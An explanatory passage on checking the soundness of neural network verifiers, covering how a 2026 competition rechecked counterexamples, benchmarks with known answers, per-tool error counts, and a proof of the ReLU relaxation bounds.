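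The network also runs in rounded arithmetic, and its output can depend on the software and the order of operations. The 2026 competition therefore recomputed every counterexample with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. The counterexample's input had to satisfy the input limits exactly. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the result didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

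Ordinary bugs are at least as serious a risk. Before running their comparison experiments, Henriksen and Lomuscio found a bug in Neurify that could have produced incorrect results for convolutional networks. They confirmed it with Neurify's author and fixed it as well as they could. This bug is separate evidence from the false results that Brix and Noll later reported, and both concern a widely used research tool.

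### Known answers and proofs of the rules

On most benchmarks, the correct answer is unknown if no tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition address this. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas, half of them solvable, into networks with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. SoundnessBench contains 60 problems, some with planted counterexamples that standard gradient attacks rarely find.

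| Tool | Wrong on SAT ReLU | Wrong on SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 8 |
| CORA | 1 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 |

These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every case counted involves unsound bounds. Still, even the winning tool gave a wrong answer, so anyone writing a verifier should run both sets.

Another useful test is the Relusplitter benchmark, which rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network's function stays the same. A verifier may time out on the rewritten network, but it must never give the opposite of its answer for the original.

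Tests can only find errors, whereas a proof can rule them out for a bounding rule. For the parallel ReLU relaxation, one has to show that

uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

whenever l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u. Multiplying by u − l, which is positive, leaves four simple inequalities. For z ≥ 0 they reduce to −lz ≥ 0 and z ≤ u, and for z < 0 to uz ≤ 0 and z ≥ l. An automated solver for logical and arithmetic constraints can check all four, and if someone has typed a wrong sign, it returns values of l, u and z for which the rule fails. A separate induction over the layers then extends the result to the whole network.

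Such a proof covers the rule but not rounding or the code that implements the rule. A third option is for the verifier to output a proof of each result, which a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.
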